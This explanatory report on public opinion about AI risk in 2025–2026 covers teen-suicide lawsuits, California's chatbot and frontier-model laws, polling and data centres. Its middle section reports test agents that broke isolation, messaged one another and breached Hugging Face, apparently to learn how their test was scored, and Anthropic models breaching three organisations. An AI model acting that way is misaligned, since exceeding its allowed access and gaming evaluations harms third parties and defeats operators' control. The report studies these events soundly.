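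Workers could be right to expect AI to reduce jobs overall but not take their own. If AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs, four in five workers would keep theirs. The gap between the two expectations could also mean that people accept the danger in general but can't picture losing their own job. In that case, the gap should be smaller among people who see more of AI. It would be larger if they instead used AI's mistakes to reassure themselves.

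In *Substance or Spectacle?*, Ford (2026) analysed Pew data on about 5,100 workers. Among those who expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, 59 per cent of people who used AI at least several times a day also expected a major impact on themselves, compared with 49 per cent of similar people who used it less. Among workers who expected no major impact in general, heavy use made no difference. Ford concludes that experience of AI makes the risk feel more personal.

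This is some of the best support for the idea that contact makes a danger less abstract, but it has serious weaknesses. Pew collected the data in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so most of the heavy use must have involved older products such as recommendation systems and voice assistants. Pew also asked about a "major impact", which Ford treats as concern, but a worker might have hoped the impact would be good. Ford acknowledges that heavy users may have had more exposed jobs, or used AI more because they already connected it with their work.

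People who fear for their own jobs may still not want the government to act. In Seismic's focus groups, participants cared deeply about work but rarely connected the threat to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position in some other way. A bookkeeper who thinks this way might sign up for an evening course without changing how she votes. This makes the top rank of jobs in the message test harder to interpret, because the most compelling message may be about a problem people expect to handle alone.

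This could help explain why such a common worry has had little political effect. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, observe that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, even though many people expect it to transform work. That could change if many people lost their jobs at once, because unemployment is harder to see as a personal failing when everyone in the office has lost their job.

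If voters did demand action on jobs, the resulting measures might not reduce the risk of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to broad measures that would also guard against catastrophe, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers, but they admit that it might lead only to narrow or symbolic ones. Their main example is suicides linked to chatbots. The broad measures suit this harm well, because a chatbot that encourages suicide is a dangerous product and a test might catch it. Participants in their focus groups also kept returning to two such cases, the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

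The measures are a much worse fit for job losses. A worker who fears replacement is more likely to want retraining grants, better unemployment benefits or limits on layoffs. None of these makes advanced AI easier to control. A system could pass every safety test and still replace a bookkeeper, and companies would be more interested in buying it if it did the job well.

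## Teenagers' deaths after talking to chatbots, and the laws that followed

If anger about an everyday harm ever produces rules that also guard against catastrophe, it may well be anger about chatbots that harm children.

Two deaths drew most of the attention. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In autumn 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws within two weeks of each other, one on companion chatbots and one on catastrophic risk from AI.

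### What the parents allege and how the companies answer

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. The chatbot played a character from *Game of Thrones*, according to Fortune (2026). Garcia also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders that year.

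*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University, quotes the company's defence. The company argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, and that courts had dismissed similar suits over music, films and video games. It also argued that product liability law doesn't apply to a service or to ideas. The maker of a defective product can be liable for harm even if it was careful, whereas someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence.

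In May 2025 the judge rejected the free-speech argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Lawyers disagree about whether she also decided that the chatbot is a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) interprets the ruling as treating the chatbot as a product. Her order treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for those about the ideas it expressed.

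In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury heard Garcia's case. The companies didn't disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

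Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025, in the first suit of its kind against the company. Their son had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. They allege that it cut him off from the people close to him and became his "suicide coach". They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them, because the company prioritized keeping him engaged.

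OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a filing that November, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also said he had broken its terms of service, which forbid users to ask about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to behave (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*).

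Both sides rely on the same sealed chat logs, so outsiders can't tell whose excerpts are fairer. Both accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot might recommend a helpline a hundred times and still do harm in the rest of the conversation.

The Raine case is still undecided. In early 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated it with 11 others, and by December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI again argues that it provides a service, not a product.

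Children are the best-known victims, but they aren't typical. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, whose deaths led to suits in the original group. In later suits, plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped adults plan violence, including a mass shooting at Florida State University.

### A danger that parents could picture

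Newspapers covering these deaths could print a boy's photograph and quote what the chatbot had told him, whereas the extinction warnings of 2023 had no victim to name. Lawsuits also gave reporters a reason to return to the story with each filing, reply and hearing. Many readers had the product on their own phones or had watched their children use it for homework.

Parents were already uneasy before the Raine case became public. In Seismic's five-country survey of June 2025, 52 per cent of parents worried about their children becoming friends with an AI, and 69 per cent worried about their children having a romantic relationship with one. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that a parent can picture a child's suicide far more easily than biased algorithms or extinction. This fits the availability heuristic and the high rank of child-safety messages in the paper's test.

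The cases may have been more frightening because familiarity with chatbots had made people feel safe. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, in April 2026. Mathias had used ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions, and his father said the family never worried about it. Many Americans expect AI to harm society more than it harms them personally. They might feel less safe after learning of a death in an ordinary family that had felt safe too.

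But people can draw a narrow lesson from these deaths. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) quotes a statement in which Habib said, "AI is beneficial to humanity." He expects it to help cure cancer, but objects to companies letting it talk to children. One grieving father doesn't represent the public, but if even he can blame a chatbot for his son's death and remain hopeful about AI as a whole, people who only read about such cases can easily do the same.

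The lawsuits also accuse AI companies of releasing dangerous models to keep up with competitors. Edelson told Fortune (2025) that the Raine case would examine whether OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous version of ChatGPT "to try to win the AI race". In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl made a similar accusation about Google's Gemini. They allege that she planned her suicide with its help. She didn't attempt it. Their lawyers say Google knew the model was its most dangerous yet and released it anyway to catch up with competitors. Google responded that its search features direct people in crisis to support.

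People who worry about AI catastrophe also argue that competition pushes companies to release systems before they are safe. A reader who remembers this part of the story has a reason to worry about more powerful systems too.

### What people searched for

The best-known evidence that these cases changed public interest is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which charts worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, and the Bletchley summit that November had little effect on them.

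Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in April 2023 after reports about a Belgian man's death, in October 2024 when Garcia sued, and in August 2025 when the Raines sued. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025 and then rose.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the public responds to such deaths as it never did to the risk of extinction. The Setzer case complicates this. He was also a named child with a grieving parent, but after his mother sued, searches for "AI suicide" rose while searches for "AI regulation" didn't. The reason may be that far more people knew ChatGPT than Character.AI, though with so few cases that is only a guess.

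Other news could also explain the rise. In mid-August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and California's legislature was about to vote on several AI bills. Some people probably searched for "AI regulation" because politicians were already discussing it.

The charts also don't show how many people searched. Google Trends scores each term relative to the highest point on the chart, which it sets at 100. Suppose 200,000 people searched for "AI suicide" in the peak week and 900 searched for "AI regulation" in an ordinary one. The second term would score less than half a point and look like zero on the chart. Searches that use other phrases are missed too. Someone afraid of extinction might type "will AI kill us", which the charts wouldn't count.

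A search also doesn't show what the person wants. A student writing an essay, a worried mother and an investor in OpenAI could all look up "AI regulation". Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile, react to news and don't necessarily predict lasting political action. Their search data end within weeks of the rise, too early to show whether the interest lasted.

One possible sign of spillover in the charts is a slight rise in searches for "AI extinction" in August 2025, which the paper attributes to the much larger jump in searches about suicide. Perhaps some people who read about a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot went on to wonder what else AI might do. But the paper dates the rise to mid-August, and the Raines sued on August 26, so their case can't have started it unless the paper's date is imprecise.

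### Two Californian laws from the same autumn

On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which covers developers of the most powerful ("frontier") AI models. On 13 October, he signed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots. Both laws took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Operators of companion chatbots | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
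| Harm it addresses | Suicide, self-harm and sexual content, with extra protection for minors | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage |
| Main duties | Tell users they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise; have a procedure for users who mention suicide; remind known minors to take a break every three hours | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk; publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents; protect whistleblowers |
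| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Who can sue | People whom a violation has injured, for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general, for up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 and SB 243 hardly overlap, so a company could follow either law while ignoring the danger that the other addresses. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations would probably not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, which requires a single incident. SB 243 doesn't cover a model that helps someone design a biological weapon.

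Supporters of SB 243 and SB 53 also emphasized different harms. State senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243, and Garcia campaigned for it, citing her son's case. Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 with the backing of AI safety groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, and Anthropic endorsed it. Supporters of SB 53 talked about cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that escape human control. Technology trade groups opposed SB 53. The child-safety group Common Sense Media withdrew its support for SB 243 after late amendments weakened it.

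The order of events is strong evidence that the deaths did not produce the law on catastrophic risk. California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener based much of SB 53 on their report, which came out in June 2025. Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, when Adam Raine was still alive. The Raine lawsuit was filed about two weeks before the final votes and may have won over some hesitant legislators, but both bills were nearly finished by then.

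### The child-protection measures of 2026

In 2026, American states moved from writing rules to suing. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the accusations resemble those that Meta had settled that August over teenagers and social media. In November, Oregon sued OpenAI for $2 billion, accusing it of endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. Seven of the first eight attorneys general are Republicans and Oregon's is a Democrat, so the issue appeals to both parties.

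Families have also begun to cite SB 243 in lawsuits. The parents in the Gemini case cite it alongside older claims such as negligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*. The same week, Google, Meta and TikTok sued to block another California law, which restricts addictive social media features for children.

The British government said in February 2026 that it would bring all AI chatbots under the illegal-content rules of the Online Safety Act. The governing Labour Party had promised in 2024 to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but the announcement didn't cover that.

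The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both subjects. It bans systems that exploit people's age in ways likely to cause serious harm, and it requires developers of the most capable models to assess large-scale risks, including loss of control. The two teenagers' deaths can't explain either rule, because negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, before Setzer died. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions.

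### Whether concern for children carried over

Laws to protect children and laws against catastrophic risk mostly advanced separately. When concern for children helped efforts against catastrophic risk, it did so through alliances between politicians and campaigners. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that was meant to stop states from regulating AI for years. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who proposed removing it, argued that states needed to be able to protect children. The provision would have threatened SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, as much as SB 243, which addresses chatbots, so people who cared only about children helped to keep both possible.

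That alliance is easy to divide. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft a federal law that would override them, but to exempt state child-safety laws from the draft. Parents' groups have less reason to defend SB 53 if they are sure the child-safety laws will survive.

Some politicians pursue both issues. In September 2025 Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley. Two weeks later, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced systems for federal testing, including for loss of control. In October they introduced another bill, to ban AI companions for minors, so even they addressed the two issues separately. They had worked together on AI rules since 2023, so the testimony didn't start their interest in either subject.

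Narrow laws might still help later by building habits and institutions of oversight. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* compares this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting political programme. A state lawyer who has learned to demand OpenAI's internal safety records in a case about a teenager could do the same after a cyberattack. Court rulings may carry over best, because if the San Francisco court decides that ChatGPT is a product, lawyers will cite that ruling in cases about other kinds of AI harm.

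The families' demands can also be broad. The Habibs want OpenAI to keep children off ChatGPT until an independent party has verified that it is safe. Many safety researchers want a similar check for all advanced systems, but they want it to happen before release and cover users of all ages.

SB 243 itself creates very little of this. Legislators removed an early version's requirement for independent audits. The office that will receive the law's reports specialises in preventing suicide and would be no help in judging whether a model can break into a power grid. The threat of a lawsuit is also too weak a deterrent where the possible harm is greatest, because a company that can pay damages to 33 families could not pay for millions of deaths.

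The opposite worry is that a narrow law satisfies people and they stop asking for more. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or other dangers. He could point to the child-safety law he had just approved. Companies can also reduce the pressure for new laws by making changes themselves. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. Such steps may protect children, but they don't make the underlying models less capable or better understood.

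So far, though, demand for action has not faded. The eight attorneys general sued a year after Newsom signed SB 243, and the group of cases in San Francisco nearly tripled in 2026. But the demand has not broadened. A year of lawsuits and new rules kept attention on chatbots and children, and the reported accusations in the states' suits concern addiction, harmful messages and misled parents, not systems that escape human control.

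## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: a warned-of risk becomes an event

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Neither company knew at first what was happening. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

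METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated separately. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

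The breach is a better test of the abstractness explanation than the chatbot cases are. People may conclude from a teenager's death only that chatbots are bad for teenagers, but anyone who hears about the breach has a real example of AI acting outside its operators' control. If people worry too little about catastrophe because they lack examples, the breach should have made them worry more.

### A script rewritten between two rounds

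The research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk when the news broke. It held focus groups on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were dial tests, in which participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

Engagious expected that a script could start with problems people already worried about, such as jobs and children, and use the trust this built to introduce catastrophe. This approach didn't work well in the first round. The script included warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to persuade people that it was a serious possibility, since all three had warned about it even though they run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

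For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the breach. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that dangers which had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. Participants also began to mention films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

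The first round is evidence against the idea that everyday harms build concern about catastrophe by themselves. Participants heard about harms they already cared about, but the conservatives among them still didn't believe in the larger danger. According to Engagious, they needed an example of AI doing on a small scale what the warnings said it might do on a large one. Even an upsetting story about a lost job doesn't provide that.

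### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They wanted the Department of Energy to test AI systems for risks, and developers to report worrying incidents and be able to switch a system off in a crisis. They also backed tighter export controls on AI chips, states' right to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres.

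At least the first three could reduce catastrophic risk, so people may not need to fear a catastrophe to support measures against it. Someone who distrusts AI companies has enough reason to want their products tested. On this evidence, campaigners could win approval for such rules without making the danger feel closer. But the groups didn't have to choose between these rules and, say, cheaper health care.

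The conservatives were wary of "more regulation" in general but preferred specific measures. Some conservative men worried that if the United States restrained itself, nothing would restrain China, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. The liberals liked the specific measures too, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

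### How much credit the breach deserves

Engagious published no scores and didn't give the number of participants. If each of the four types of participant had one group of ten people per round, the study would have had 80 participants, and a couple of talkative people could have shaped the mood of a group. The published summary doesn't name a client, but it calls one script "pro-safety" and another "opposition", which suggests that whoever paid for the study wanted stricter rules. Participants didn't believe much of the opposition script, which promised great advances in health, food production and the economy, but a client on that side might have written a more convincing one.

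The two rounds differed in other ways besides the breach. The second script included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics and would explain why people brought up films. Engagious dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, because users didn't think it applied to them, and said instead that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better. Anthropic's disclosure also came between the rounds.

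Of the changes to the script, removing the executives makes the results hardest to interpret. Conservatives had been unmoved by Musk, Altman and Amodei, and may have disliked being lectured by them. Suppose conservatives gave the catastrophe part of the first script 40 points out of 100 and the same part of the second script 60. If removing the executives alone would have raised the score to 52, then mentioning the Hugging Face breach accounts for only 8 of the 20 points.

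An experiment would settle this by randomly assigning several hundred people to hear each of four versions of the script: one with the executives, one with the breach, one with both and one with neither. Until then, the Engagious groups are a promising lead. They offer a good account of how a real incident might persuade people, but they can't show how many it would persuade.

### What the autumn polls asked

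Two Reuters/Ipsos polls provide the closest thing to a national before-and-after comparison. In October 2026, 62 per cent of voters said AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, about the same share as in August 2025. The breach, the Anthropic disclosures and the September calls for a slowdown all happened between the two polls.

Other pollsters asked related questions, though few asked the same one before and after July. The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times that 64 per cent of adults in AP-NORC's October poll thought AI was developing "too fast". AP-NORC gave no earlier figure, but Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives one from February and YouGov (2026) gives one from May. Quinnipiac University surveyed people about AI's effect on daily life in March and repeated the survey in September. Bloomberg's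 *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports the March result.

| What people said | Before the breach | After the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI could get out of control and endanger humanity | About the same as after (Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025) | 62% (Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% (Bloomberg, March 2026) | 53% (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) |
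| AI is moving too fast | 63% (Pew Research Center, February 2026); 71% (YouGov, May 2026) | 64% (Los Angeles Times, October 2026) |
| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | – | 73% (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) |
| It is extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control | – | About 80% (Los Angeles Times, October 2026) |

None of the first three rows shows a rise clearly larger than the differences between polls. The big change came before the breach, when Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026.

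The figures on pace are less alike than they look. Sixteen per cent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 per cent, leaving hardly anyone undecided. Among people who gave an opinion, 75 per cent told Pew that AI was moving too quickly, and 65 per cent told AP-NORC the same. This apparent fall may have arisen because people who would have told Pew they weren't sure chose "about right" when AP-NORC asked. This difference in options could easily hide a real change of several points in either direction.

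The last two questions have no earlier results to compare with, so they can't show how the breach affected public opinion. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect the country's workers as wanted it to keep AI under control.

Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears, reported that autumn, cannot show how the breach affected public opinion, because the interviews took place from 7 to 21 April 2026, three months before it. Two fears about AI made the survey's top ten for the first time. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, an article on a Greek news site, reports that 51.9 per cent of the 1,221 respondents were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, which ranked third, and 49.7 per cent feared that it would harm the economy, which ranked seventh. Chapman had never asked these questions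 before, so neither fear could have made the list in earlier years, however frightened people were. People who fear what AI will do to politics may also be thinking of faked videos of candidates rather than long-term risks.

### Signs of a rise in September

Some figures did go up. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 20 September said AI was having a negative effect on society. That was up from 36 per cent in August and the highest figure since the pollsters began asking in March. But the three-point rise could be chance, because two polls of 1,277 people can differ by nearly four points through sampling alone, assuming the August poll was about that size.

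YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September and makes a stronger claim, as its title suggests. The latest rise on Existential Risk Observatory's open question about the causes of human extinction is consistent with that claim.

But any rise in September may be due more to that month's warnings than to the breach. An Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger of extinction, and his colleague Evan Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

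### Why the breach left so little trace

Low awareness is the simplest explanation for the flat figures. Most of Engagious's participants knew nothing about the breach a month after Hugging Face disclosed it. If 30 per cent of Americans heard about the breach and the share of them who were concerned rose by ten points as a result, the national share would rise by three points. Two polls of 1,000 voters each can't reliably detect a change of less than about four points.

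Awareness of the breach may have grown after the focus groups ended, since OpenAI and METR didn't publish their reports until 26 August. By late September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, The Straits Times reported. The true share may be lower, because people like to appear informed. Even so, much of the country had noticed that something was wrong in the AI industry, yet the Reuters/Ipsos figure on losing control was no higher in October than a year earlier. Low awareness can therefore explain why the breach had little effect, but it is a weaker explanation for why the events of the whole summer and autumn had so little.

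Another possibility is that most of the people who could be persuaded were already worried. This fits the September survey by Quinnipiac University Poll, in which 91 per cent thought it important to establish guardrails for AI, leaving few people to persuade. It fits the question about losing control less well, since 38 per cent of voters had not said that AI could endanger humanity. Some of them are surely firm sceptics. In the Politico poll by Public First, 15 per cent of Americans saw a very low risk that AI would destroy humanity and 7 per cent saw none, according to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*. Another 15 per cent couldn't answer, and they at least could have become more worried.

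The question may also be too coarse to detect large changes of mind. A voter who thought in 2025 that AI had a one in a hundred chance of escaping control might have agreed that it "could" happen. If the breach raised her estimate to one in three, she would give the same answer in 2026. The Politico poll used a finer scale. Seventeen per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. A shift from "moderate" to "significant" would show up there, but there seems to be no earlier result on the same scale for comparison.

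Pollsters can also accidentally make public opinion appear to shift by changing the questionnaire. YouGov has explained how two of its polls on whether AI might end humanity differed. One first asked how likely humanity was to end at all and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. It also asked about concern only if people hadn't called extinction by AI impossible.

### Two parties moving in opposite directions

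A flat national figure can also hide large changes that cancel out. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) shows that this happened on its question about concern and excitement, where the national figure has barely moved since 2023.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
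| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 45% | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by ten points among Democrats and fell by ten among Republicans. The changes were largest at the ends of the political spectrum. Concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans.

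Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found the same pattern in people's confidence that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident of this. By August 2026, the figures were 44 per cent for Democrats and 56 per cent for Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed.

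The breach can't have started the parties' drift apart, because Pew's last survey was in June, but it may not have been enough to overcome it. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and Republicans who take their lead from him have a reason to see an incident like Hugging Face as a technical mishap. In late May, 66 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, but only about half told AP-NORC in October that it was developing too fast. Among Democrats, the figures were 71 per cent and about three-quarters. Because the polls came from different pollsters, they are only weak evidence that the parties were still drifting apart after the breach.

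Concern that AI will end humanity has risen among liberals without a matching fall among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, it rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026 among liberals, and went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their change alone would add nearly five points to the national figure. A YouGov survey from late 2024 suggests that much of the rise is recent. MarketingProfs reports that only 36 per cent of all adults in that survey were concerned about AI ending the human race.

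This is the best evidence that worry about extinction has grown rather than stayed flat. It also counts against the idea that most people who could be persuaded were already worried, at least among conservatives, since more than half of them were not concerned and that share did not change. Conservatives heard about the same incidents as liberals, if they heard about them at all. The Engagious groups suggest that many conservatives might respond to a plain account of the breach, but outside a focus group they would often hear about it from a politician or news channel with its own view of AI regulation.

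### Reactions outside the United States

People in other rich countries gave similar answers that September, though these polls also have no results from before the breach for comparison. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that across these countries, between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 45 and 51 per cent favoured a pause in development. On average, 12 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 17 per cent in the United States.

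In Britain, almost one in four adults told the polling company Opinium that warnings about AI threatening humanity had led them to use AI less or stop using it, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was about a third. Most of those who changed their use had cut back rather than stopped. Using AI less or giving it up is closer to a sacrifice than agreeing with a statement is, but nobody checked how much they actually used it. The warnings in Britain had come from Hubinger and from King Charles, who spoke of "existential dangers" if AI fell into the wrong hands. It seems that warnings from the right person can affect people even without an incident to back them up.

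A Russian survey from 3 to 6 November 2026 asked 1,800 adults whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18 per cent called them definitely justified and 41 per cent somewhat justified, while 31 per cent called them exaggerated. Russians over 60 were the most worried, with 68 per cent considering the fears justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. In AP-NORC's American poll, younger people were more worried about AI's speed. If that summer's news had been the main influence on people's views, one might have expected the same age pattern in both countries.

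### People who expect extinction and rank it low

The breach may have convinced some Americans that AI might kill everyone, but a poll from a few weeks earlier suggests that this would have done little to change their priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

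These figures imply that only about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. The other 4 per cent who ranked it that high didn't think extinction likely, so presumably they had other reasons, such as jobs. About 7 per cent of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares rough, but the difference is clearly small.

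Perhaps "likely" was a casual answer, like many of the extinction estimates that people gave in 2023. A real incident could make such a belief firmer, and something like that seems to have happened to Engagious's participants in August. But people with firmer beliefs would still have to work out what to do about the risk. In AP-NORC's October poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better able to handle it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who wanted more regulation and was frustrated with Trump for opposing it, told the Associated Press that she didn't expect the Democrats to do better.

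## Data centres and the US midterm elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected a new Congress, and some voters in ten states also voted on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI companies use to train and run their models. Supporters of restrictions on data centres won almost every local vote. For many people, a data centre planned nearby is the most concrete form AI takes, so the election shows how they act when AI no longer feels abstract. It is harder to tell whether anger about data centres also makes people more willing to act to prevent an AI catastrophe.

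### What people object to

A data centre takes up a lot of land, uses huge amounts of electricity and water, and provides few long-term jobs. The United States had 710 in operation and another 1,062 planned in June, according to a research firm cited by Reuters (2026). Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) describes noisy cooling systems and a growing number of gas turbines that send black smoke over the neighbours. Developers often ask politicians to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may not know which company is coming.

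People who live nowhere near a data centre also worry about electricity prices. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans that June, 77 per cent feared that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares in both parties. A household can't tell from its bill how much of an increase is due to data centres. The industry says that operators intend to pay for the power they use.

Opposition to local AI data centres grew quickly. The news service The Center Square reported that in June 2025, 46 per cent of registered voters opposed one in their community and 36 per cent supported it. A year later, Reuters/Ipsos found that 57 per cent were opposed and 14 per cent were content to have one nearby. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* describes a CNBC poll from October 2026, in which 63 per cent opposed one within ten miles of home and 13 per cent supported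 it. The pollsters offered different answer options, but among people who took a side, opposition rose from 56 to 80 and then 83 per cent.

### How they became a campaign issue

Power bills were already an issue in the November 2025 elections. Abigail Spanberger, who won the governorship of Virginia, made data centres' energy demands one of her campaign themes (Goldman, 2025, *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*).

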